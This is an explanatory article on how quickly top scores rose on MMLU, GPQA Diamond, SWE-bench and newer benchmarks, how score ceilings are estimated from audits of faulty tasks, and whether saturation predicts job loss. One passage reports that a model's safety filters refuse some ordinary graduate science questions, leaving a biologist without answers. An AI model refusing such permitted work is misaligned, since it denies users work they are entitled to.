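# Benchmark saturation speed as an indicator of AI capability and job loss: what MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench scores show

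## What MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench test, and what saturation means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, resemble exams, with hundreds or thousands of questions, an answer key and a percentage score. Since 2020, the best models have risen from low scores to near the maximum on one benchmark after another. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best scores are this high. Many people think that if models can go from failing a test of expert knowledge to passing it within two years, the experts' jobs may soon be at risk.

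People often cite MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench in this argument. The three benchmarks test quite different things, and "human level" performance means something different on each.

### MMLU

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the title that gives the benchmark its name. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. An easy question, from high school mathematics, is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 (the answer is 76). A much harder one, from professional medicine, is about a man with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery. The test-taker must pick which of four blood vessels,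 if damaged, would explain his test results.

The score is the share of questions the model gets right. Random guessing yields 25%, so low scores overstate how much a model knows. A model that knew a fifth of the answers and guessed the rest would get 40%.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two human baselines for MMLU. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, scored 34.5%. The expert figure, 89.8%, is an estimate, not a measured score. For exams with published statistics, the researchers used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the medical licensing exam. For the rest, they made what they call an educated guess. The estimate combines the expected scores of different specialists, such as a top medical candidate on the medical questions and a top law candidate on the law questions, and no one person achieved it across all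 57 subjects.

### GPQA and its Diamond subset

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, in November 2023. It has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so guessing yields 25%. Specialists in those fields tried to write questions that a web search would not answer. One physics question, at the level of a graduate course in quantum computing, describes a noisy process that degrades a quantum state and gives four sets of matrices that might represent it. A solver can derive the right set or eliminate the options that break the mathematical rules any such set must obey.

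Two experts in the relevant field and three skilled people from outside it tried each GPQA question. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the experts, who held or were pursuing PhDs, got 65% right. The outsiders got 34%, not far above guessing, after spending more than 30 minutes per question on average with unrestricted web access. The expert figure rises to 74% if mistakes the experts later recognised are discounted. Both expert figures cover all the questions the makers collected, before they discarded any.

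Most GPQA scores in the news refer to Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts agreed on and most non-experts got wrong. This selection makes the test cleaner, but the original experts' scores on it are no longer a fair baseline, because a question was kept only if they had answered it correctly or made an obvious slip. A fair comparison needs new experts, and OpenAI recruited some with PhDs for *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 model. A news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* puts their score at just under 70%. The announcement gives neither the number of experts nor their time limit, so the familiar "PhD level" line on GPQA Diamond is rough.

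### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests programming with tasks from real projects on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and discuss their code. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and also changed the project's tests, the small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and discarded those where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

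The model receives the text of the issue, about 195 words on average, and the codebase, about 438,000 lines on average. It has to return a change to the code. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the issue is that the login function queries the database even when there is no username to look up. The human fix added two lines that make the function stop early.

The model never sees the tests. It solves a task only if its code passes all of them, both the ones that failed because of the original bug and the ones that check that everything else still works (a median of 51 per task). Random guessing would score close to zero. The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

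That score also depended on which files the model was shown. A codebase of this size was too long for the models of the time to read, so Jimenez and colleagues used a simple search program to choose the files. When they instead gave Claude 2 the files that the human programmer had edited, it solved 4.8% of the tasks. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and repeated attempts. A rising SWE-bench score can reflect a better model, a better scaffold or both, which is much less of a concern with multiple-choice questions.

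Some of the original tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests required something the issue didn't mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the first attempt to fix this. In 2024, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. This subset, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard version.

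Neither version has a human baseline like those of MMLU and GPQA. Jimenez and colleagues did not test engineers under the model's conditions, with only an issue and an unfamiliar codebase, and with the tests hidden. People score 100% only in the sense that every task comes from a fix a programmer once wrote, and that programmer may have known the project well, could ask colleagues, and often wrote the tests too. Claims that a model has reached "human level" on SWE-bench are therefore not based on a measured human score.

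### What counts as saturation

People call a benchmark saturated when the best models match the human baseline, when they reach the highest achievable score, or when their scores are so close that the benchmark no longer shows which model is better. These events can be years apart.

Matching humans is the least stable of these criteria because it depends heavily on which humans are compared. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the paper that introduced MMLU, so it had beaten the Mechanical Turk workers before the benchmark was public. Models took years to pass the expert estimate of 89.8%. In OpenAI's results of September 2024, its GPT-4o scored below that estimate, at 88.0%, and its o1-preview scored above it, at 92.3%.

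A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score that an able and honest solver could get. It is below 100% whenever the answer key contains mistakes or the tests reject correct code. If the ceiling is 94%, a model that scores 93% has only one point left to gain, even though it appears to have seven.

Bunching is easier to put into numbers. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the loss of reliable power to tell the top models apart, at scores close to the ceiling. They take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error, the amount by which such a gap would typically vary through the luck of which questions are on the test:

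R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]

Here m is the number of questions, though Akhtar and colleagues use its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the differences between the top five models' scores are within the noise, and close to 0 when the scores are clearly different. They count 0.7 or above as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied reached that level.

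The index depends heavily on the choice of m. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, the top five models on GPQA Diamond score from 82.9% to 87.7%, a gap of 4.8 points. If m is the square root of 198, the standard error is about 13 points and the index is a high 0.88. If m is the full 198, as in the usual textbook formula, the standard error is 3.6 points and the index is a low 0.16. Even then, the gap is smaller than the roughly 7 points a standard significance test would require, because it is hard to separate good models with only 198 questions. When Akhtar and colleagues varied m across benchmarks, the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed, but only 18.3% of benchmarks kept the same label, so the ranking is more reliable than the count of 29.

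GPQA Diamond stayed useful for more than a year after a model overtook human experts on it. OpenAI's o1 passed the company's PhD experts in September 2024, scoring 77.3% on a single attempt. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, argues in its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the benchmark was "only really saturated in winter of 2025". By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described it as clearly saturated. The testing company Vals AI has since stopped running it on new models. In Vals AI's final standings in *GPQA Diamond*, dated 1 September 2026, the top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between first and third is 0.75 points, or one and a half questions, while Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA Diamond scores at around 2 to 3 points.

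MMLU lost its usefulness in the same way. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) argues that MMLU scores show little about the best models now that they exceed 90%. The paper gives this as a reason for building a harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam.

Top models can also tie well below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. Their example is LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to keep its questions out of training data. Its top five models scored within about one point of each other, at around 79%. A new kind of model may break a tie like that, whereas a tie at the ceiling is permanent. The saturation index cannot distinguish the two, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench gets 0.99, one of the highest values possible, and so counts towards the 29.

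Telling saturation from stagnation requires finding the highest score a benchmark fairly allows, which takes work. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose slowly from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the models had reached the limit of their ability or had no fair tasks left to solve. OpenAI had engineers review the tasks that a model kept failing, and concluded that faulty tests caused many of the failures.

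### From a score to a forecast about jobs

Saturation speed is how fast the best score on a benchmark moves from low to near the ceiling. It could help predict employment only if it were a leading indicator, which is a measure that changes before the thing it predicts, by a lead regular enough to forecast from. Economists use building permits this way to forecast construction, because builders generally need a permit before they can start on a house and usually start within months of getting one. If benchmark scores ran two years ahead of changes in one occupation and fifteen years ahead in another, they would be little help in predicting when either would happen.

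GDPval is OpenAI's collection of office tasks from many occupations. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, takes its paper to mean that OpenAI hoped it would be something like a leading indicator of automation. He thinks it has not worked out that way so far, because gains on GDPval do not seem to show up fully in productivity statistics.

The popular inference from fast saturation to job loss has three steps, and any of them can fail while the other two hold.

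The first step infers capability from a score. It fails when scores rise for reasons other than skill, such as contamination, where a benchmark's tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data. Barring outright cheating, Burnham considers this step fairly safe if the result is read narrowly, to mean that a model that does well on GPQA Diamond will also do well on other self-contained graduate science problems. OpenAI was similarly careful about o1, writing that its win over the PhD experts did not make it more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

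The next step is from capability to finished work, meaning work that a client, an employer or the maintainer of a software project would accept. Scientists spend very little of their week answering four-option questions. GDPval is much closer to real employment, but Burnham points out that it gives the model the documents it needs and usually asks for a single document in return, while an employee has to work out what is needed and from whom. Florian Brand, who worked with Burnham on a report about GDPval, compares its tasks to fixing bugs. AI now does much of the bug fixing that software engineers used to do, which has changed how they spend their days but has not automated the whole profession.

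The last step, from AI finishing work to a change in the number of jobs, depends on employers and customers as much as on AI. A company has to adopt the system and reorganise around it. If the work becomes cheaper, customers may also want more of it, so the number of people doing it could fall, stay the same or grow.

Adamczewski admits to having been misled by this chain. If told in 2020 that AI would one day answer questions like those in GPQA, Adamczewski would have predicted far larger economic effects than had appeared by the time models were getting half of such questions right. Burnham is less troubled, because investors and customers have put enormous sums into AI. In Burnham's view, people were right to take the benchmarks as a sign that something big was coming, even if they misjudged its shape and timing. Economic statistics alone cannot settle this, because inflated scores, unusable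 output and slow adoption would all produce the same pattern of high test scores and little economic change.

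## How quickly the best scores rose, 2020 to 2026

The best MMLU score took more than three years to rise from 44% to 90%. The best GPQA Diamond score rose from about 39% to more than 90% in roughly two years, and the best scores on some newer benchmarks have gone from low to high in under a year.

| Benchmark | Score at or near release | Passed human baseline | Passed 90% | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
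| MMLU | 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) | December 2023 with pooled answers, by September 2024 without | Same dates | 92.3% (o1, September 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | About 39% (GPT-4, November 2023) | September 2024 | By December 2025 | 96.3% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| SWE-bench | 1.96% (Claude 2, 2023) | No measured baseline | No known date | Few results since Verified replaced it in 2024 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | No measured baseline | By June 2026 | 93.9% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
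| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 23.3% (2025) | No measured baseline | Not reached | 80.3% (2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | No measured baseline | Not reached | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 18.8% (December 2025) | No measured baseline | September 2026 | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) | September 2026 | September 2026 | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

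### MMLU, GPQA and SWE-bench

Most of the rise in MMLU scores came early. The best model scored 67.5% by June 2022, and OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023. When a model first passed the expert estimate of 89.8% depends on how the models are tested. In December 2023, Google announced a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, based on 32 attempts at each question. With a single attempt and five solved examples in the prompt, the same model scored 83.7%, less than GPT-4. By September 2024, o1 had scored 92.3% without pooling answers from several attempts.

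After that, developers mostly switched to other benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's September 2026 model, gives scores on dozens of benchmarks, but none for MMLU or any version of SWE-bench. A series like this ends when companies stop publishing scores, so its last entry may be lower than what current models would score.

The best GPQA Diamond score rose fastest in the benchmark's first year, from about 39% to o1's 77.3% in ten months. After that, scores had less room to rise. xAI's Grok 4 scored 87.5% in mid-2025, and the directory There's An AI For That lists 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

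The choice of human baseline changes the date when models passed experts on GPQA by about three months. The experts OpenAI recruited scored just under 70%, which models passed in September 2024. The reference site LabIndex lists 81.3% for the experts who originally checked the Diamond questions, which models passed that December, when OpenAI announced 87.7% for its o3 model.

Scores on SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified should be plotted separately. When OpenAI released Verified in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of its tasks and 16% of the original ones. Removing tasks that engineers had judged unfair roughly doubled the model's score. A line from Claude 2's 1.96% on the original benchmark to the latest scores on Verified would therefore exaggerate the progress.

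The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55.0% to 71.7% at the end of 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, and then took a year to reach 80.9%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. CodingFleet, which sells access to coding models, reports in *Claude Fable 5 complete review* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.9% in June 2026. By then OpenAI had abandoned the benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked solutions.

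### The successors

SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is a harder benchmark of the same kind. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while Verified covers only Python. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but also estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

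Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Its makers tested questions on leading models and removed those the models could answer, which partly explains the low scores at launch. The best score was 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a record of 74.2%, with tools.

FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. On its first three difficulty tiers, the best score was 2% in late 2024, 24% after OpenAI announced o3, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, added a harder fourth tier in the summer of 2025. The best score on that tier was 18.8% in December 2025, according to the prediction site Manifold (2025). Six months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the first three tiers and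 88% on the fourth, according to the technology news site The Decoder. GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6% on the fourth tier, which OpenAI rounds to 98%.

The Tier 4 scores of 88% and 97.6% are for a second version of the tier, so they are not strictly comparable with the 18.8%. Vellum, a company that makes tools for AI developers, points out that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. But that access cannot explain Anthropic's 88%, and most of the rise had happened by then.

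ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore to work out the rules and the goal before it can win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the benchmark, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. Its human baseline is the median number of actions that successful players needed on each level. Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% for Astra, up from 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the steepest rise in the table, and it depends more than any other on how the test was run.

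### Choices that change the score

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses, its word for a scaffold. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other uses OpenAI's features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. When Astra was set to do little reasoning, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, respectively.

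The standard harness compares models on equal terms, and the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Both are reasonable, but mixing their scores in one series is misleading. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of the launch quoted OpenAI's estimate that Sol would have scored about 30%, not 7.8%, in Astra's harness. On that estimate, the rise from Sol to Astra in the same harness was from about 30% to 99.9%. If Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, the rise there was from 7.8% to 62.7%. Both gains are very large, but smaller than the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% that comes from mixing the two harnesses.

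On coding benchmarks the effect is usually smaller, but it can change which model is ahead. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the same tasks with two scaffolds. The model scored 50.5% with a basic scaffold that offers only a command line and 54.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% with the basic scaffold, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. GPT-5.4 leads by about four points on the developers' figures, but Opus 4.6 leads by about six when both models use the basic scaffold.

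Small models can gain much more from a good scaffold. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, went from 37.4% to 52.1% when CAIS switched it to Codex. A fifteen-point rise in a series of scores could come entirely from better software around the model. Such a rise still counts as progress for someone interested in jobs, since employers buy the whole system, but it is weak evidence of how fast the models themselves are improving.

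Tools similarly affect scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Vellum lists Anthropic's results as 65.0% with tools and 60.9% without for Claude Fable 5.1, and 63.6% with tools and 56.6% without for Claude Opus 5. The tools include web search, and because people discuss the questions online, a model could look up answers. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its earlier Mythos Preview model, describes how Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the benchmark, had another model review the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had looked it up in such a source. The 8% score from early 2025 was without tools, so a fair comparison is with the score of about 61% without tools in September 2026. The often-quoted rise to 74.2% relies on a score obtained with tools.

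Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first try and 99.2% within four tries. The second figure is relevant only if somebody can easily tell which of the four answers is right. This is often possible for code with good tests, but much less often for a legal memo.

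More recently, refusals have complicated the scores. Anthropic's safety filters stop Claude Fable 5 from answering some questions and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with this fallback and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. The lower score is not good evidence that Fable 5 knows less science than o1 did in 2024, but it may be more realistic for a biologist whose questions keep triggering the filter.

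There is little sign that developers inflate their models' scores on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models with its own runs and found no statistically significant differences. For GPT-5, the published score was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%. Six of the seven scores reported by developers were higher than Epoch AI's, but the seven averaged only about one percentage point higher. Testers have few decisions to make with multiple-choice questions. The larger disagreements over SWE-Bench Pro and ARC-AGI-3 arise because an agent's score depends on its software, budget and time limit as well as on the model.

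A series of best scores never falls, and it describes the best system on the market, often at its most expensive setting. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. On a saturated benchmark, the gap between the best model and the others is small. The six models in OpenAI's September table all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. On newer benchmarks, the gap can be large. Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% on FrontierMath Tier 4, compared with Astra's 97.6%, and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with Astra's 99.9%. A firm that uses last year's model, or a cheap one, may have a system that scores far below the record.

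### What forecasters expected

Early forecasters expected much slower progress than occurred. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had helped create MMLU, commissioned a forecasting contest on Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score each June from 2022 to 2025 on four benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options. For June 2022 they expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the best model got 67.5%. On MATH, where the best score was 6.9% when they made their forecasts, they expected 12.7% and the result was 50.3%, close to their forecast for 2025. Both results fell outside their 90% ranges. They were slightly too optimistic on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of image recognition under deliberate attack.

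Hypermind's forecasters missed again the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that in the summer of 2022 their median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt estimated at the time that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%, and GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. Steinhardt's own forecasts, registered in July 2022, did much better, and the results on both benchmarks fell well inside the expected range. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, also did much better. Steinhardt concluded that people who knew the field had become fairly good at forecasting benchmark scores, while generalists with strong records in other areas still underestimated them. Results on two benchmarks are limited evidence for that conclusion.

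The forecasts for 2025 were closer. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran a survey around the end of 2024 that drew 421 people. Epoch AI gives these median forecasts for the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing code) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
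| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, underestimated them on Cybench and OSWorld, and were almost exactly right on FrontierMath. Some argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the middle of a benchmark's range, which led them to predict that SWE-bench Verified scores would approach the ceiling slightly earlier than they did.

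This record is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and o3's results raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard made their forecasts after the announcement. The participants were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their success shows that people who expected fast progress were about right for a year, but it is little evidence of how forecasters in general would have done.

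Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made predictions about a week before o3 was announced. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the top score. The largest surprises in these contests came from single results like o3's. Google's Minerva model, for example, raised the best MATH score from 7% to 50%. Forecasters who extend a smooth trend will miss such jumps, but forecasts that assume a jump every year will often be too high.

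The survey's participants were roughly right about benchmark scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that a better one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. This suggests that people who can predict benchmark scores may still misjudge economic effects.

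In 2026, progress in mathematics was again faster than forecasters expected. Early in the year, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought the best score by December would most likely be 60% to 70%, and gave a 4% chance of 90% or more. Astra passed 90% in September. Cotra had expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath's first three tiers by the end of the year, but Fable 5 had reached 87% by June.

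Results outside mathematics are more mixed. Cotra had also predicted which of ten practical tasks AI would manage by the end of 2026, and checked those predictions in August for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted on average, but progress varied widely. AI had solved the hardest problem of the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, but was still far from being able to organise a 100-guest wedding.

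Some people expected even faster progress. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI begins to automate AI research and then improves very rapidly. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events have moved at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

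## Finding the true ceiling: wrong answers, broken tests and leaked solutions

Most of the benchmarks above contain some wrong reference answers or bad tests, and it helps to know how many before interpreting a trend in scores.

The ceiling depends on two quantities. Let f be the share of tasks that mark correct work as wrong. Let g be the share of those tasks on which an able, honest solver gets the point anyway, through luck or by happening to make the same arbitrary choice as the task's author. Then

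ceiling = 1 − f(1 − g)

If 10% of tasks are faulty in this way and nobody can pass them, the ceiling is 90%. If a good solver passes a quarter of them, the ceiling is 92.5%. Tests that accept wrong work do not lower the ceiling, but they give points to models that have not done the task, so an auditor has to count them separately.

Estimating f requires someone to check the tasks. A random sample gives a fair estimate, but it wastes experts' time when faults are rare. Checking only the tasks that strong models fail is quicker, but it misses tests that are too loose, because models pass those. Statistics can also help find faulty questions. In a sound benchmark, models that get one question right tend to get the others right, so a question that breaks this pattern is worth checking. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a search of this kind that picked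 out 50 questions per benchmark, and reviewers confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them.

### Wrong answers in MMLU and GPQA

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject. The experts judged whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key listed that option. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty.

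The faults are concentrated in a few subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty, and 33% had the wrong answer in the key. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that does not appear anywhere. The answer key for one logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as right and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the two are equivalent.

MMLU's ceiling would be 93.5% if models lost the point on every faulty question, but they get credit on some of them. In Gema and colleagues' results for virology, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% overall and 91% on the sound questions. The sound questions make up 43% of the sample, so they account for about 39 of the 60 points. The other 21 came from faulty questions, which means the model got credit on roughly 37% of those. If that rate held across the benchmark, the ceiling would be about 96%. The 92.3% that o1 scored in 2024 was therefore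 one to four points short of the maximum.

GPQA Diamond, with its expert-checked questions, is much cleaner. A new group of experts reviewed the 198 questions for *FindTheFlaws* (2025), and seven proved unreliable because the new experts disagreed with the original authors. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 168 benchmarks and found major faults in five GPQA Diamond questions and minor ones in nine. They call a fault major if no solver, however expert, could work around it. When people reviewed 56 of the major faults the model had reported, drawn from 12 benchmarks, they fully confirmed 73%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical search to flag six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions as suspicious. Strong models had converged on the same option marked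 wrong, which can mean that the answer key is wrong or that the option is a well-designed trap, so some of the six may be fine.

If five to seven questions are lost, the ceiling would be between 96.5% and 97.5%. The best score Artificial Analysis has measured is 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers, so scores have almost no room left to rise.

The record score on Humanity's Last Exam, 74.2%, may also be closer to the ceiling than it looks. Wang and colleagues found major faults in 137 of the 500 questions they sampled, or 27%. If all of these faults were real and models lost the point on each faulty question, the ceiling would be about 73%, slightly below the record. If only 73% of the findings were right, the ceiling would be about 80%, leaving about six points for improvement instead of the apparent 26.

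### Too strict: the audit of SWE-bench Verified

Programming tasks can be flawed in ways that exam questions can't. Programmers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check one particular fix, not every fix that would work.

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) were flawed. In 49 of the flawed tasks the tests were too strict, in 26 they checked for features that the task description did not mention, and seven had other problems.

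A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too strict. The task is to make Pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers have noted in their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses another name fails before the tests run. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the tests cover unstated features. The original change fixed three problems in one function, and the tests check all three, but the task description includes only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

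The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, so if no model could pass them, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which is 2.7 points, or about 13 tasks, lower. In that case, the slowdown of the previous six months would be weak evidence of what the models could do, because they had few fair tasks left to solve.

But models can score above 83.6%. That ceiling assumes that the other 362 tasks are sound and that no model can pass a flawed one, and the second assumption is false. GPT-5.2 had already solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Four months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.9%, about ten points above the ceiling. Even if it solved all the other 418 tasks, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 flawed ones.

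Aggarwal and Hu (2026) estimated a similar ceiling with a different method in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judge whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail. They flagged a task as too strict only if both models gave that verdict. On tasks that people had already classified, this method caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23.4% of Verified. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. With f at 23.4% and g at 31%, the formula gives a ceiling of 84%. The close match with OpenAI's figure is partly luck, because some of that 31% may come from memorised solutions, which should not count towards g.

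Aggarwal and Hu checked the judgements that tests were too strict by having Opus 5.5 loosen the offending requirements and then retesting 2,186 solutions that had failed. This time, 61% passed. Loosening any test can let bad code through, so they also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions then passed. The difference suggests that many of the rejected solutions were correct, though not all of the 61%. If all of the 61% were correct, the leading systems' scores would rise by up to 12 points.

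### SWE-Bench Pro and the withdrawn recommendation

When OpenAI gave up on Verified, it recommended that other developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, in July 2026, it published an audit of that benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI put the total at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task in which the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

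Others have audited the same 731 tasks. To get reliable tests for its own benchmark, *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a model to rate the tests' quality and kept only 461 tasks. Scale AI, which made the original benchmark, carried out the largest audit with the AI company Reflection AI. For a new version, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), they combined AI audits with 404 hours of work by 23 engineers, and repaired or dropped 480 tasks.

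| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | Who judged | What counted | Share of the 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI agents and a researcher | Broken tasks | 27.4% |
| OpenAI | Five engineers per task | Broken tasks | 34.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | One model | Major faults only | 11.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | One model | Major or minor faults | 31.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Two models in agreement | Tests that are too strict | 35% |
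| *SWEPatchTest* | One model | Tests below a quality threshold | 37% |
| Dan and colleagues | Models, then engineers | Any task-specific repair or removal | 66% |

The figures differ mostly because the teams counted different things. The 66% includes 228 tasks that needed repairs only to the grading setup or the environment, for example because scripts ran far more tests than necessary. The instructions left out requirements in 141 tasks, or 19%.

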